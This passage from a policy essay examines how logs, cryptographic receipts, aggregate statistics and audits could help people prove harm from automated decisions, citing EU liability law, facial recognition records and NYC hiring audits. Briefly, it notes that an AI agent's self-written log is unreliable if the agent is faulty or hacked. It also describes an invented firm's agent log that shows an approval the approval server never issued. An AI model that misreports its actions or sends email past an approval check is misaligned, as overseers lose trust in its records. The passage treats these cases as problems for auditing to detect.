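4. If he still faces excessive difficulty, for example because the software is so complex, he only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court must then presume what he has shown to be likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by proving that the app could not have recommended such a high dose.

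Under the directive's preamble, lacking a logging function that the law requires counts as a breach of safety rules. Once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, a provider that ignores it could therefore face a presumption that its system is defective. But a facial recognition system that does not log non-matches complies with Article 12, so this presumption would not help a passer-by. A company also only has to disclose the evidence it has, so it does not fail to disclose evidence that it lawfully deleted before the dispute.

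A more basic obstacle is that the law covers only certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. According to the preamble, purely financial loss, an invasion of privacy or discrimination does not by itself create liability. This rules out the passer-by's complaint, Marta's lost salary and Irena's lost benefits.

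Irena might have a claim if the suspension of her payments had caused medically recognised depression. She would normally have to sue the software's manufacturer, not the agency that used it. She would also have to persuade the court that a wrong fraud score makes software unsafe in the directive's sense, and it is doubtful that it does. She would still have to prove her illness and show at least that the software had probably contributed to it.

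### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that could have covered many of these people. It would have applied to harm caused by someone's fault, including any damage that national law compensates, such as discrimination in hiring. A claimant could also have relied on it against the organisation using the system.

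A person who suspected that a particular high-risk system had harmed her could have asked the provider or user for evidence before suing. If they refused and her claim was plausible, a court could have ordered them to preserve and disclose the evidence. If they disobeyed, the court would have presumed that they had breached their duty of care. Marta would have been much better off than under *Meister*, which gives an applicant no right to such information.

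The proposal also allowed the court to presume that a fault, once the claimant had established it, had influenced the system's output, if this was reasonably likely. But she would still have had to prove that the output, or the lack of one, had caused her damage. Someone who could not show that the system had dealt with her would probably have failed at this point. The preamble also excluded damage caused by a human decision in which the AI had only given advice, so an employer could have argued that its recruiter merely consulted the score.

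The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later argued that the directive would not have produced uniform rules, since each member state would have implemented it in its own way. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who led its work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty that benefits large technology companies.

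Virkkunen had a point, because the proposal let states be more generous to claimants than its minimum rules required, which the Product Liability Directive generally does not allow. But withdrawing the proposal did not make the law uniform either, because claims over AI that discriminates or causes purely financial loss still depend on each country's liability rules, alongside EU equality and data protection law.

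### The case for and against fuller logs

The best argument for fuller logs is that nobody can measure how well a system performs from its matches alone. Suppose a police log contains 20 matches, and 5 of them, or a quarter, were wrong. If the cameras scanned 1,000 people, the system wrongly flagged one in 200. If they scanned 100,000, it wrongly flagged one in 20,000. Article 12 does not require the police to record how many people were scanned, so an auditor could not tell which rate was right. The auditor also could not tell how many wanted people the system had missed.

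Privacy is the main argument against keeping such logs. If the police had logged every face in the Croydon pilot and kept the entries for the AI Act's minimum period, they would have collected hundreds of thousands of face scans, nearly all of people they had no interest in. This is a convincing objection to storing faces, but a weak one to recording the threshold or the number of people scanned.

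Others object to the cost, which was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the duties. Companies will probably spend less on storing the logs than on designing them, controlling who can see them and answering questions about them. If an entry in a hiring log takes up two kilobytes, a million applications need only two gigabytes.

More record-keeping can also lead people to distort the records. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues on how record-keeping for accountability changes organisations. Most of those who had noticed a change thought it was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events into favourable categories or falsified entries. The automatic logs in Article 12 should be less open to this than reports written by staff, but the provider still chooses which events the software records.

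## Receipts: proof held by the person affected

The logs that the AI Act requires stay with the organisation that an affected person might want to sue. A receipt would give her the proof instead, and the organisation could then delete its own copy. Suppose the company that rejected Marta, the 57-year-old planner, had used screening software that issues receipts. The procedure would have five steps:

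1. The software writes a record of its version, the time, the purpose and the outcome, such as "model 4.2, 3 March 2026, 02:14, planner vacancy, not passed to a recruiter".
2. It adds a long random number and runs both through a hash function. The result is a cryptographic commitment, a 32-byte code that fixes the content of the record without revealing it.
3. The company adds the code to a public log that is append-only, meaning that anyone could detect a later change or removal.
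4. It sends Marta the record, the random number and a short proof that her code is in the log, all under its digital signature.
5. It erases its own copy of the record and the number, so that only the code remains.

In a dispute, Marta would give a court the record and the random number, and the court would recompute the code. Changing one character would produce a different code. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) compares a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope, which nobody can read or swap. The random number stops anyone from guessing the outcome and testing the guess against the log, much as the salt did in London's Wi-Fi trial.

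### A proof of 640 bytes

The log is a hash tree. The company hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, is left. Changing any entry would change the root.

Marta can show that her entry is in the tree without having the other entries. In a tree of eight entries, she needs three hashes: those of the entry next to hers, the neighbouring pair and the other four. Each doubling of the tree adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of about a million entries takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. The court combines her code with the 20 hashes in turn and checks that the result matches the published root.

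Logs of this kind already help protect the web. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. For a log with a million entries, proving that the latest version still contains everything in an earlier one takes at most 21 hashes. The log's operator also signs a timestamp for each certificate it accepts. If the operator cannot later show that the certificate is in the log, the timestamp is evidence against the operator. Marta could use the company's signature in the same way.

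A dishonest operator could still show Marta a tree that includes her entry and show the court one that doesn't. To prevent this, outsiders have to make sure everyone sees the same root. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing commitments somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. IETF's draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) has other parties sign the log as well, and it puts the proof inside the certificate. Marta's receipt should also contain her proof, because requesting it from the log would reveal which entry she cared about.

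### What Marta could prove

The receipt would show that the company had committed to this exact record by the date the root appeared. The date matters because, as Brandes argues, a reader cannot tell an accurate record written later from a rationalisation. Derek Mobley had to infer from the timing of his rejections that software had handled his applications, whereas Marta would have the company's signed statement that software had handled hers.

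But the statement could be false and still pass every check, like the false record that Brandes built. A receipt also cannot show that the rejection was lawful or that the company deleted its copy. And unless the record includes Marta's name or something only she holds, she could have got it from a friend.

The four items in the record may also be too few. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) argues that someone reviewing a decision needs the inputs, the circumstances at the time and the version of the system that made it. The paper gives the example of Lufthansa, whose pricing software raised fares by up to 30 per cent after a competitor went bankrupt. The German competition authority cleared the airline, which had shown, among other things, that its cheaper seats were about to sell out. A passenger's receipt could contain her own fare but not everyone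 else's bookings. Similarly, if the software ranked Marta against 200 other applicants, her receipt would not contain their details.

Aler Tubella and colleagues accept that exhaustive records may conflict with data protection. Giving the inputs to the person concerned eases that conflict, but if she loses them, the proof is gone. The company can also fairly complain that people will produce only the receipts that help them, and that it cannot put those receipts in context once it has deleted its own copies. In hiring, it may not be allowed to delete them so soon, since American employers must keep applications for at least a year. A receipt would then mainly stop the employer from altering its record, and would also give the applicant proof that lasts longer than that record.

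### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

Marta's receipt says nothing about how the company treated the other applicants. For this, Kroll and colleagues add zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The company would make three commitments:

- A, to its decision rule, before it knows who will apply;
- B, to one applicant's data;
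- C, to the outcome for that applicant.

The company would then publish a proof that applying the rule in A to the data in B gives the outcome in C. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the contents of A, B or C. If the company uses the same A for every applicant, the proofs together show that it applied one rule to all of them. It could also prove something about the rule, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's sex were different. Publishing the source code would not achieve this, because a reader could not tell whether the company had run that code.

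Random choices can also be made checkable. A benefits agency that says it picked Irena at random for a home visit might have repeated the draw until her name came up. The agency could rule this out by deriving the draw from a single number it does not control, such as a public lottery result, so that an overseer could reproduce the draw.

A rule applied to everyone can still discriminate, as Deliveroo's ranking did. The proof also does not check whether the data is correct. If a credit bureau had confused two people, the proof would still show that the lender had applied the right rule, even though it used the wrong person's data. Kroll and colleagues concede that the methods can be inefficient for some applications.

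A company might also publish a commitment that it later cannot open, because it lost the key or committed to meaningless data. Kroll and colleagues think an overseer could then assume the worst about the contents, which they compare to an adverse inference. Under Rule 37(e), the American rule they cite, a company that was only careless might avoid that inference. With a receipt, Marta holds the random number herself, so she does not need the company to open the commitment.

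*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the same tools to surveillance orders, whose targets cannot be told without spoiling the investigation. Judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to what they have done and prove in zero knowledge that their actions were consistent. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* extends the idea to cases where the rules are secret too. The target still learns nothing at the time, but if the government notified her years later, she could check that it had not rewritten the order.

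### Signed records of what AI agents do

Recent work on signed records often concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending emails or making bookings. An agent normally writes its own log, which is unreliable if the agent is faulty or hacked. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service an agent contacts should sign a receipt instead. If the agent books a flight, the airline's system signs a description of what it received, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and adds it to a public log. The owner can then check what the agent did without relying on the agent or the company that runs it.

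*Mandato* (2026) keeps a log of the agent's actions but replaces sensitive details with commitments. Each record *rᵢ* gets a hash that also covers the previous hash, *hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)*, so nobody can change an early record without changing every later hash. The system regularly timestamps the root of a hash tree over recent records. In the EU, a timestamp from an approved provider creates a legal presumption that the data is intact, which would be very useful to somebody like Marta in court because the other side would have to prove tampering.

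The chain in such a log cannot reveal an event that the system never recorded, so *Mandato* goes too far when it says an auditor can verify from the log that it is complete as well as intact.

These designs protect the person who uses the agent, not the people it makes decisions about. *Right to History* (2026) is an extreme case, since it keeps the log on the owner's computer. If a recruiter's agent rejects Marta, the recruiter gets the record. But Figuera's idea could be adapted for her. The employer's system receives the score from the vendor's software, so it could sign a receipt for the applicant, which would make it hard for a company like Workday to argue that there was no evidence of a score. However, the employer and the vendor might both prefer not to create a receipt. Figuera acknowledges that services could collude with an agent's operator and currently have no reason to issue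 receipts.

### *Mekić v. X*: a restriction without a notice

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires a kind of receipt, without any cryptography. Under Article 17, a service that restricts a user's content because it considers it illegal or contrary to its terms must send the user a statement of reasons. (A copy without personal data goes into a public database if the service is an online platform.) The statement must cover:

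- what the restriction is and how long it lasts;
- the facts behind it, and whether software detected the content or made the decision;
- the legal or contractual ground;
- how to challenge it.

Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, did not get a receipt. In October 2023 he posted on X, formerly Twitter, about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse images. X's software associated the post with child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account. His posts vanished from search results and from the timelines of people who did not follow him, and the site stopped suggesting his name. He found out only because other users told him. He sued 11 days later, and in January 2024 X's lawyer wrote to explain what had happened and to say that X had lifted the restriction.

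On 5 July 2024, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) held that hiding an account in this way falls under Article 17 and that X's messages to Mekić did not meet its requirements. X said it had emailed him in November 2023, but he denied receiving the email. The judge disregarded it because X could not show that it had arrived. X also argued that, given its size, it could not be expected to send the statements Article 17 requires. The judge replied that large platforms have more duties of this kind. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believed this was the first ruling on Article 17 and shadow banning, the practice of limiting someone's visibility without telling them.

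Mekić was right about Article 17 but gained little from it. The judge refused to declare that X had acted unlawfully and did not order it to send him a statement of reasons, because Mekić now knew the reasons and had not claimed any harm from the missing statement. Mekić received $1.87 for breach of contract, the price of his paid subscription for the days in question. Under this approach, a platform can stay silent until a user finds out and sues, and then supply the reasons.

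His GDPR claim achieved more. After a court ordered X to give him his data, the company handed over notes from its moderation system with large parts blacked out. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and rejected most of the redactions, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). The court let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, because people running bots could use the times to learn how quickly the system reacts. The ruling came on 14 April 2026, two and a half years after the restriction, and X faced a fine of €4,000 for each day it did not comply (MLex, *X must grant user access to his own data*, 2026).

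The judges thought it was enough for Mekić to know the day of each action. A woman who wants to match a receipt to her walk past a camera would need more than the day, so how detailed a receipt should be depends on what its holder has to prove.

Article 17 covers only restrictions imposed because of illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms. If the platform shows a post to fewer people because it predicts little interest, it does not have to tell the author. This gap resembles the problem with advertisements.

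### Estonia's data tracker and consent receipts

Since 2017, Estonia has had a data tracker that lets residents log in to the state portal and see which institutions have looked up their data. The country's public databases exchange information over a shared network called X-Road. In each participating database, a filter picks out the queries that involve personal data and records them. A resident who finds a query from an agency she has had no dealings with can ask for an explanation.

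She does not have to suspect anything first, which is a great advantage over an access request. But the state keeps the entries, so she has to trust it not to leave any out. The tracker covers only the databases that have joined, and a query in a criminal investigation may have to stay hidden to avoid warning the suspect. Like the inquiry record at an American credit bureau, the tracker shows that somebody looked at her data but not what they decided.

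Consent receipts are closer to the design in this section, because the person gets a copy. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group, published a specification for them in 2018, and the standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification in 2023. The receipt records who asked for the data, for what purpose, and when the person agreed, which is useful if the company later rewrites its privacy notice. However, it does not record what the company then did with the data. The police do not ask passers-by for consent, so their cameras would not generate any receipts.

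### Skipped receipts

An organisation can defeat all of this by not issuing a receipt, as X did. The log will still look complete, because nothing in it shows that an entry was never made.

An auditor needs a second record from somebody else to find the gap. Zhao describes an invented firm that requires a person to approve any email with an attachment before its AI agent sends it to outsiders. The agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window before one such email. The mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, shows that the email was delivered. But the separate server that issues approvals has none for that email, so the firm's claim to have followed its policy fails. An auditor of hiring software could compare the number of rejection emails with the number of receipts. This check doesn't work for an advertisement that the platform never showed, because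 there is no email to count.

Web certificates have a neater solution. Browsers are meant to reject any certificate that is not in a log, so issuers have to log their certificates for them to be usable. The law could copy this for some decisions. If the office that pays Irena's benefits could not stop a payment without a valid receipt, the agency would have to issue one for its decision to take effect. This works only where someone other than the agency has to act on the decision.

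A regulator could check whether a vendor issues every receipt by sending in test applications. If the vendor skips 5 per cent of receipts at random, 60 applications have a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one missing receipt (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A vendor that skips receipts only for people with gaps in their work history would be harder to catch, because the test applicants would need such gaps too.

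### Receipts that become tracking tokens

A receipt can also expose its holder. In Figuera's design the description is encrypted, but each entry in the public log carries a code derived from the agent's access token so that the owner can find her receipts. Anyone else can use the code to group entries that share a token and see which services signed them. This may be acceptable for a program that books flights. But if a clinic, a lender and a benefits office all logged receipts for Irena under one code, that code would resemble the permanent codes in London's Wi-Fi trial, and someone who knew about one of her visits could discover the others.

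The remedy is to give every receipt a fresh random number and nothing that repeats across receipts. The log should also publish its entries in batches, because an entry that appears at 3.07 pm is easy to link to the only person at the counter at that time. These measures don't protect the receipts on the affected person's phone, which together record her dealings with officials and companies. A violent partner or a border guard could force her to unlock the phone.

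### A lookup filter for number plates

The police cannot send a receipt to a passer-by whose name they do not know, and asking for her name would be more intrusive than the scan. Drivers are a partial exception, because they know their own number plates. The police could keep a lookup filter (computer scientists call it a Bloom filter), which answers whether a camera has read a particular plate but contains no list of plates. It works like this:

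1. The filter starts as a row of about 96,000 bits, all set to 0.
2. When the camera reads a plate, a hash function with a secret key turns it into seven positions in the row, and the software sets those bits to 1.
3. The software deletes the plate.
4. A driver later submits her plate, and the software computes its seven positions. If any of them is still 0, the filter does not contain her plate. If all seven are 1, it probably does, although other plates may have set the same bits.

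For *n* plates and a false-positive rate *p*, the filter needs −*n* ln *p* / (ln 2)² bits. With 10,000 plates and a rate of 1 per cent, that is 95,850 bits, or about 12 kilobytes.

The value of a "yes" depends on what else the driver can show. If a parking ticket already puts the chance that she passed the camera at 50 per cent, a "yes" raises it to 99 per cent. If she is simply one of five million drivers, 10,000 of whom passed the camera, a "yes" raises the chance to only about one in six. A "no" is conclusive unless the camera misread her plate.

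The filter stores far less data than some police forces do now. Dutch police have stored the plates and locations of millions of cars for four weeks at a time since 2019, according to Privacy First's *Hof Den Haag betwijfelt rechtmatigheid ANPR-cameratoezicht* (2026). Privacy First is suing the Dutch state over this practice, and the Court of Appeal in The Hague has questioned whether the practice is lawful.

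But anyone who holds both the filter and the key can test every possible plate. A current British plate has two letters, two digits and three more letters, so there are at most 1.2 billion combinations, which a computer running a million tests a second would get through in 20 minutes. False positives give drivers some protection, because a search of the roughly 40 million registered vehicles would produce about 400,000 wrong matches along with the 10,000 right ones. They give no such protection if the police test only one driver's plate. They also protect commuters less over time. Only about 4,000 of the wrong matches would appear in the filters for two days, and 40 in those for three, so cars that pass the same camera every day would soon stand out.

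The police could therefore hold the filter while a regulator holds the key, so that neither could search alone, and the regulator could answer only a car's registered keeper. A registered keeper could still check where his wife had driven their car. The Bavarian motorist won his case without proving that a device had read his plate, so a filter would be worth this risk mainly where a claimant has to prove a particular scan, for instance to get damages.

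### Why the same method fails for faces

Two photographs of the same face produce slightly different templates, whereas a number plate has the same characters every day. A hash function turns even slightly different inputs into unrelated codes, so the code from Tuesday's scan of a woman's face would not match the code from the photograph she submits on Friday.

Even after the numbers in the template are rounded, two pictures of the same person may give different templates. Suppose a template has 128 numbers and, after rounding, each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being the same in both pictures. The chance that all 128 agree is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. Coarser rounding would raise that chance, but it would also make strangers' templates match more often.

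Cryptographers have methods that tolerate some differences between two readings of the same face. If these methods could recognise her from a new photograph, anyone else with a photograph of her and access to the system could use them too. The police would in effect have the searchable log of faces that no-match deletion is supposed to prevent.

She might do better with proof that she was there, which does not have to involve her face. A camera van could broadcast a signed code that changes every minute, and nearby phones could store it without sending anything back. The code would not be conclusive, because a friend could pass it to her, and the software might not have detected her face even if she was within range. But it would be better evidence than a train ticket, and the police would not have to record anything about her.

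## Aggregate logs: proof about a system without records of individuals

A code on her phone could show that a woman came near a police camera, but not how likely the software was to scan people there. For that she needs figures about the system, which the police can keep in an aggregate log, a record of how a system was used, in counts and settings, with no entry for any individual. It contains:

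- when and where the system ran;
- the software version and settings, such as the threshold for a match;
- how many people the system processed;
- how many people in each group, such as each age band, got each outcome.

It should also give the reason for using the system, as German judges required of the Bavarian police.

### Two calculations for a court

In a hypothetical case, a woman wants to prove that police cameras scanned her face. The police log shows 6,000 faces, and the council's pedestrian counter shows that 10,000 people walked past, so the software scanned about 60 per cent of them. If she passed twice, the chance that it missed her both times is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, so the chance that it scanned her at least once is 84 per cent.

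That is well above the usual civil standard of more likely than not. But it would not be enough if she sued in a US federal court over future scans, because *Clapper* requires a threatened injury to be "certainly impending".

The police could dispute the calculation in two ways. The software may have missed people for reasons that don't change, such as their height or the side of the street they use. It would then tend to miss the same people again, and her second walk would raise her chance of having been scanned only a little above 60 per cent. The software may also have counted some people more than once. If the 6,000 faces belonged to only 4,000 people, it scanned 40 per cent of passers-by, and her chance after two walks falls to 64 per cent.

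Judges can also be wary of statistics alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts driver said a bus had forced her off course, but she could show only that the defendant ran the only licensed bus line on that street. The court held that this was not enough. The woman at the camera has a better case, because she can testify that she was there, and the police meant to scan everyone in view.

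In the second example, an employer's log shows that its software advanced 120 of 1,000 applicants aged 50 or over and 200 of 1,000 younger ones. The rates are 12 and 20 per cent, a ratio of 0.60. US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a million times. The standard error is √(0.16 × 0.84 × 2/1,000), or about 1.64 percentage points, so the 8-point gap is about 4.9 standard errors.

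Marta, the rejected 57-year-old, could use these figures to make a prima facie case without seeing anyone else's application. They are much weaker evidence of what happened to her. If older applicants had advanced at the younger applicants' rate, 80 more of them would have got through. The software rejected 880 older applicants, so the chance that Marta was one of those 80 is only about 9 per cent.

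### The limit set by differential privacy

Exact counts can reveal what happened to an individual. If a log shows that two people over 60 applied for a job and neither advanced, anyone who knows that a neighbour was one of them learns that the neighbour did not advance. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to published statistics, so that one person's presence barely affects them.

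A privacy parameter, ε, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. Including the data can raise or lower that probability by a factor of at most *e*^ε, which is about 2.72 when ε = 1. For a table that counts each applicant once, the software can meet the ε = 1 limit by adding a random number to each count. That number will be between −3 and 3 about 95 per cent of the time.

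The noise hardly affects the claim about older applicants. If it changed 120 to 123 and 200 to 197, the ratio would rise only from 0.60 to about 0.62.

The effect on a claim about one person is much greater. Suppose an expert designs a test for whether the figures include Marta, and it gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time when they don't. When they do include her, the test can detect this at most 2.72 × 5 per cent of the time, or about 13.6 per cent. This limit applies however good the expert is, even if the expert has every other applicant's data. A judge who began 50 per cent sure that the figures included her could end up at most 73 per cent sure.

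Well-protected aggregates can therefore support a claim about a group, but they cannot prove that a particular person is in the data. If Marta could use the published figures to prove that she had applied, her current employer could use them to prove it too. The calculation about the camera still works because it uses the share of passers-by scanned, which is almost the same with or without any one passer-by, but the person making the claim has to supply the evidence that she was there.

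The protection weakens if the operator keeps publishing figures about the same people. If a commuter appears in the counts for two days, each published with ε = 1, the 13.6 per cent limit rises to about 37 per cent. After three days it is 95 per cent, although a real test would probably do much worse. The usual remedy is to limit how often each person can be counted. A camera system that deletes every face cannot do this, because it cannot recognise someone it has already counted.

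### The Metropolitan Police's deployment records

*MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), published by London's Metropolitan Police, lists each use of live facial recognition up to 16 October. In the entry for Brixton on 14 May, for example, the cameras ran for 7 hours 20 minutes at a crime hotspot, with 17,585 people on the watchlist and a threshold of 0.64. They scanned an estimated 39,729 faces and produced 25 alerts. All the alerts were correct, and they led to 15 arrests.

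Someone who works in North End, a shopping street in Croydon, could find 30 deployments there since January in the London list and compare the dates with her shifts. But the list gives only the length of each deployment, so she cannot tell whether the cameras were running when she went out at three o'clock. It also omits the software version and any breakdown by age, sex or ethnicity. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) gives start and finish times, but not the threshold.

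Its estimates count faces rather than individual people, so they can include the same person more than once. Cameras at four sites in west London detected a total of nearly 293,000 faces on 30 and 31 August, but they could have counted the same person at all four sites on both days.

Some entries contain mistakes. For Bromley on 29 September, the list shows seven alerts and four arrests but classifies none of the alerts as true or false. For Uxbridge on 1 October, it gives a false alert rate of 0.00008 per cent, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is about 0.008 per cent. An entry for North Finchley is dated 2 March but appears among those for early June. Its watchlist of 17,760 also fits June, when the lists were longer, so a claimant could probably show which date was right. Related columns like these make a log easier to check than a total alone.

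Exact counts can sometimes help an individual when noisy ones cannot. On 6 August, the cameras at Leicester Square produced one alert, which led to one arrest. The person arrested could point to that log entry, but anyone who saw the arrest could also connect the entry with them.

Campaigners use such totals to argue that the cameras are not worth the intrusion. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported that the British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations without a correct alert. That is useful evidence about proportionality, and obtaining it did not require anyone to prove that they had been scanned.

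### The Transparency Database

The EU's Transparency Database is a much larger public record. It collects anonymised copies of the statements of reasons that online platforms send under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission counted about 3.8 billion statements in the six months to early September 2026. Statements drop out of the search page after 180 days but stay in downloadable files, according to the Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024). Someone who discovers a problem late can therefore still use them.

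The database has a separate entry for every decision, so it is not strictly an aggregate log. But outsiders cannot match an entry to a user or a post, which makes the database mainly useful for its totals. Platforms must also publish totals in separate transparency reports, and the two sets of figures should agree.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared them for the eight largest social media platforms in the second half of 2025, using all 630 million statements the platforms had submitted. The table gives some of their results for restrictions that a platform imposed under its own terms, without anyone having reported the content:

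| Platform | In the database | In the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

YouTube's own report contained more than 170 times as many restrictions as the database. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days, and half of its statements arrived about a month or more after the decision. It marked nearly all of them as not automated, even though it had acted almost instantly. That label could easily mislead a user trying to find out whether software had restricted her account.

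Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined the database's first 100 days of data and found many inconsistencies, with X's data the worst. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) attributes such problems partly to self-reporting, which lets platforms choose what they disclose.

The researchers could find the mismatches because the law makes platforms report the same activity twice. Comparing the two reports is useful, but it does not show which figure is wrong. Since both figures come from the same company, even Facebook's fairly close agreement does not prove that either is true.

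### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires some employers to publish the kind of comparison Marta would need. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated hiring tools must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The audit calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. The law requires these ratios for sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so the audit would not have revealed the gap between older and younger applicants. The law also sets no minimum ratio.

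For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for these documents as if they were applying for jobs. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. City rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

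The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. This probably reflects what employers choose to publish more than how the tools perform. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for audits and not posted them. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, since a rejected applicant could use them in a discrimination suit. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation.

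Even a published ratio may not describe the employer that rejected her. Employers that use the same vendor's tool can pool their data, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an audit can leave out certain periods if it discloses the omission.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

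Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that New York City had received very few complaints. Better telephone routing would help, but people who don't know that software scored them have no reason to call. The comptroller's recommendation that the city look for leads beyond complaints is therefore more promising. The city accepted most of the recommendations, and the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

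### AUDIT: adding up secret numbers

Intelligence agencies and courts may be unwilling to share even their totals, because a sudden rise in one court's surveillance orders could alert a suspect. *AUDIT* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that can publish a national total while keeping each judge's number secret. It uses multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data.

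Suppose three judges have approved 12, 7 and 20 orders. In a simplified version, they could add these up as follows:

1. Each judge splits their number into three random parts that add up to it. The judge with 12 orders might choose 45, −60 and 27.
2. Each judge sends one part to each of three servers, which different courts run.
3. Each server adds up the parts it has received and publishes the sum.
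4. Anyone can add the three sums together to get the total, 39.

No server's operator can work out a judge's number unless the operators pool the parts they hold. AUDIT's calculation follows the hierarchy of the courts, and Frankle and colleagues found it efficient enough for the whole federal judiciary.

The totals supplement the cryptographic commitments and consistency proofs that *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes for the same system. New Electronics' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* describes a public ledger on which officials who secretly request data commit to revealing the request later. The proofs can show, for example, that the police asked a company only for data the judge had authorised.

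A person could not learn from these totals that the government had watched her, but they could make her suspicion look less speculative, as the official count of targets did for Wikimedia. In 2018, MIT News reported in *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* that the researchers hoped to build a prototype with federal judges. No federal court appears to have adopted the system since.

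### False counts

A judge using AUDIT could still enter a false number, as could a police force or an employer keeping an ordinary log. An operator that adds each day's counts to a hash-tree log cannot secretly change them later, but the counts may have been false from the start.

Outside auditors do not always solve this. *Null Compliance* cites research showing that both companies and third-party auditors reported false air pollution measurements. New York employers choose and pay their own auditors, so the auditors have a reason to keep them happy.

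A regulator can check the logs more thoroughly by creating some of the data itself. It could send 200 test applications through a hiring tool when nobody else is applying, and check that the counts rise by 200, give or take a few for the noise. For a police camera, an independent pedestrian counter can show whether the logged number of faces is plausible, although it cannot show how many of those people the software scanned.

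### Small groups

The same disparity is much harder to prove with fewer applicants. If the employer's software had advanced 12 of 100 older applicants and 20 of 100 younger ones, the ratio would still be 0.60, but the gap would be only about 1.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

New York's rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. *Null Compliance* found that reports had omitted 20 per cent of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Differential privacy also distorts the figures for small groups the most, since noise of 3 barely changes a count of 120 but can turn 2 successful applicants into 5. Combining data from several years or employers makes the figures more reliable, though it can hide one employer that treats a group much worse than the others do.

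### Counting by race or age without keeping a file

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each one. The Metropolitan Police's 2025 annual report showed that 8 of the 10 people wrongly flagged by the force's cameras were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

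Whether 8 out of 10 is surprising depends on how many of the people scanned were Black, which the deployment records do not show. If half of them were, an unbiased system would produce 8 or more out of 10 about 5 per cent of the time. If a fifth were, it would do so less than 0.01 per cent of the time.

The same gap mattered in *Bridges*. British public bodies must consider how their work affects people of different races and sexes, and Edward Bridges won his appeal partly because South Wales Police had not checked whether its software was biased. The judges accepted that the force could not use its deployments to check this, because it had deleted the data of nearly everyone it scanned. The High Court noted in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) that the claimants did not rely on this duty in their case against the London force.

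The police can directly measure the face recognition software's error rates for each ethnic group by testing the cameras on volunteers who have stated their ethnicity. The deployment log then only has to show that the police used the same version and threshold. This is better than having software guess the ethnicity of every passer-by, add one to a counter and delete the guess. Some guesses would be wrong, and many people would find the guessing more offensive than the scan itself.

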